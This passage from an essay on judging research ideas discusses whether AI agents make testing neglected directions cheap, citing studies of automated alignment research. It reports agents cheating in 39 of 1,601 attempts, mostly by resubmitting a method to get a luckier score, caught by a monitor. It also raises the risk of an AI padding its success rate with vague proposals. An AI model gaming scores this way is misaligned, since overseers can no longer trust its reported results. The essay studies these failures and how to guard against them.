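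A laboratory that wants more good results should therefore probably add the directions with the next-highest average scores to its list, but it should use a lottery if it wants to find out what its graders are missing. However, Wang's evidence is also incomplete, because it covers only the 69.8% of rejected submissions whose later citations could be verified. The submissions were also finished papers, so somebody had already pursued each idea.

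### Whether AI agents make testing cheap enough

The main objection to testing neglected ideas has been cost. At the rates in the 2025 execution study, paying people to carry out 20 ideas would cost about $53,000, excluding computing costs. AI agents have greatly reduced this cost for some kinds of research.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each in model costs, and produced roughly 150 methods that could be scored. Each method took at most about $6 in model costs and half an hour of training on one graphics processor.

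The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The team implemented every accepted idea, trained a model with it three times and scored it on the same benchmarks as the agents' methods. Ideas that would otherwise have gone untested therefore got results, and nobody had to judge whether they looked promising or wait to see whether the field took them up.

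The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems that the researchers had written ideas for, taking 6.4 hours on average. But the agents had many more attempts. If one group has 150 methods and the other has four, with equal average quality, the best of the 154 belongs to the larger group 97% of the time. The agents could also revise their methods after seeing results, which the researchers could not. So Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and it doesn't show that a typical AI idea was better than a typical human one.

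The study guarded against hindsight by having each agent write a short paper explaining its method and reasons before training a model. The system locked this text before any results existed, so nobody could later rewrite the reasons to fit them. A monitor also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, which is another way of choosing winners after seeing the results.

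Agents don't necessarily pursue neglected ideas just because testing them takes little effort. On flattery, 98% of the agents' methods came from one family of techniques that already dominated the literature. When Chen and colleagues required agents to propose methods that a model judged novel, the best new method did much better on power-seeking in realistic conversations and worse on flattery. Two runs are too few to show whether neglected ideas are usually good, but one of these was clearly worth trying.

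Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, kept a fuller record of failures. Their automated system wrote 166 papers on 67 AI topics and published negative as well as positive results, so readers can tell a direction that failed from one that nobody tried. Volunteers reviewed 140 of the papers and found some strong work, but also narrow experiments, weak methods and problems with integrity. The system still discarded many ideas before testing them. Running a random sample of those ideas through the whole process would show what kind of work they lead to.

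Poor execution remains a serious objection. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 50 ideas for improving how a small model learns mathematics. When Sonnet also wrote the code, 84% of the ideas ran and produced a result, compared with 42% when GPT-5 wrote the code for the same ideas. These models are now old, but a laboratory should still record a crash as a missing result instead of a failure, and have a second agent try again. The second agent should use a different model, because two agents built on the same one may make the same mistake.

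### Directions that no cheap test can reach

Agents can test a direction quickly only if a computer can measure success. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to open-ended safety research, where people have to judge whether an answer is right. Some failures appear only when a model works on its own for days, and others are so new that nobody has built a benchmark for them. Tang's team built a system that accepted only ideas needing no human labelling and fitting a fixed computing budget. Clinical trials, new telescopes and the largest training runs remain expensive whoever proposes them.

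A laboratory that built the external-memory model today would have far better chips and ten more years of training techniques than anyone had in 2016. If the model worked, that would show that the idea was sound, but not that it was a good bet at the time. If it failed, that might only mean that today's tools suit its rival. The test would be fairer if both models used the data, computing budget and techniques of 2016, although the people running it would still know which tricks to try first.

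Giving credit to untested ideas could also reward vagueness. A proposal for a "holistic framework" can't be proven wrong if it's unclear what it predicts. Jiang classed 34 of the second system's 100 ideas as "overhyped" because a model grader rated them highly but they did badly in the backtest. He describes such ideas as typically grand but vague. Some of the 58 unmatched ideas were probably of this kind.

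A proposal should earn credit only if it names, before any test, a result that would count against it. One check is to have two people independently turn the proposal into an experiment. If they design tests of quite different claims, the proposal is too vague to grade on its results. A laboratory should list such proposals as untestable and keep them in the total, so that an AI can't improve its success rate by writing more of them.

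The rule must not penalize directions that are clear but expensive to test. When Si and colleagues trained a model using experimental results as its reward, it converged on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement, and its best results did not improve. An AI credited only for cheap tests would probably do the same. The record for a precise proposal that needs a new telescope should leave the outcome blank and include the experts' forecast and its date.
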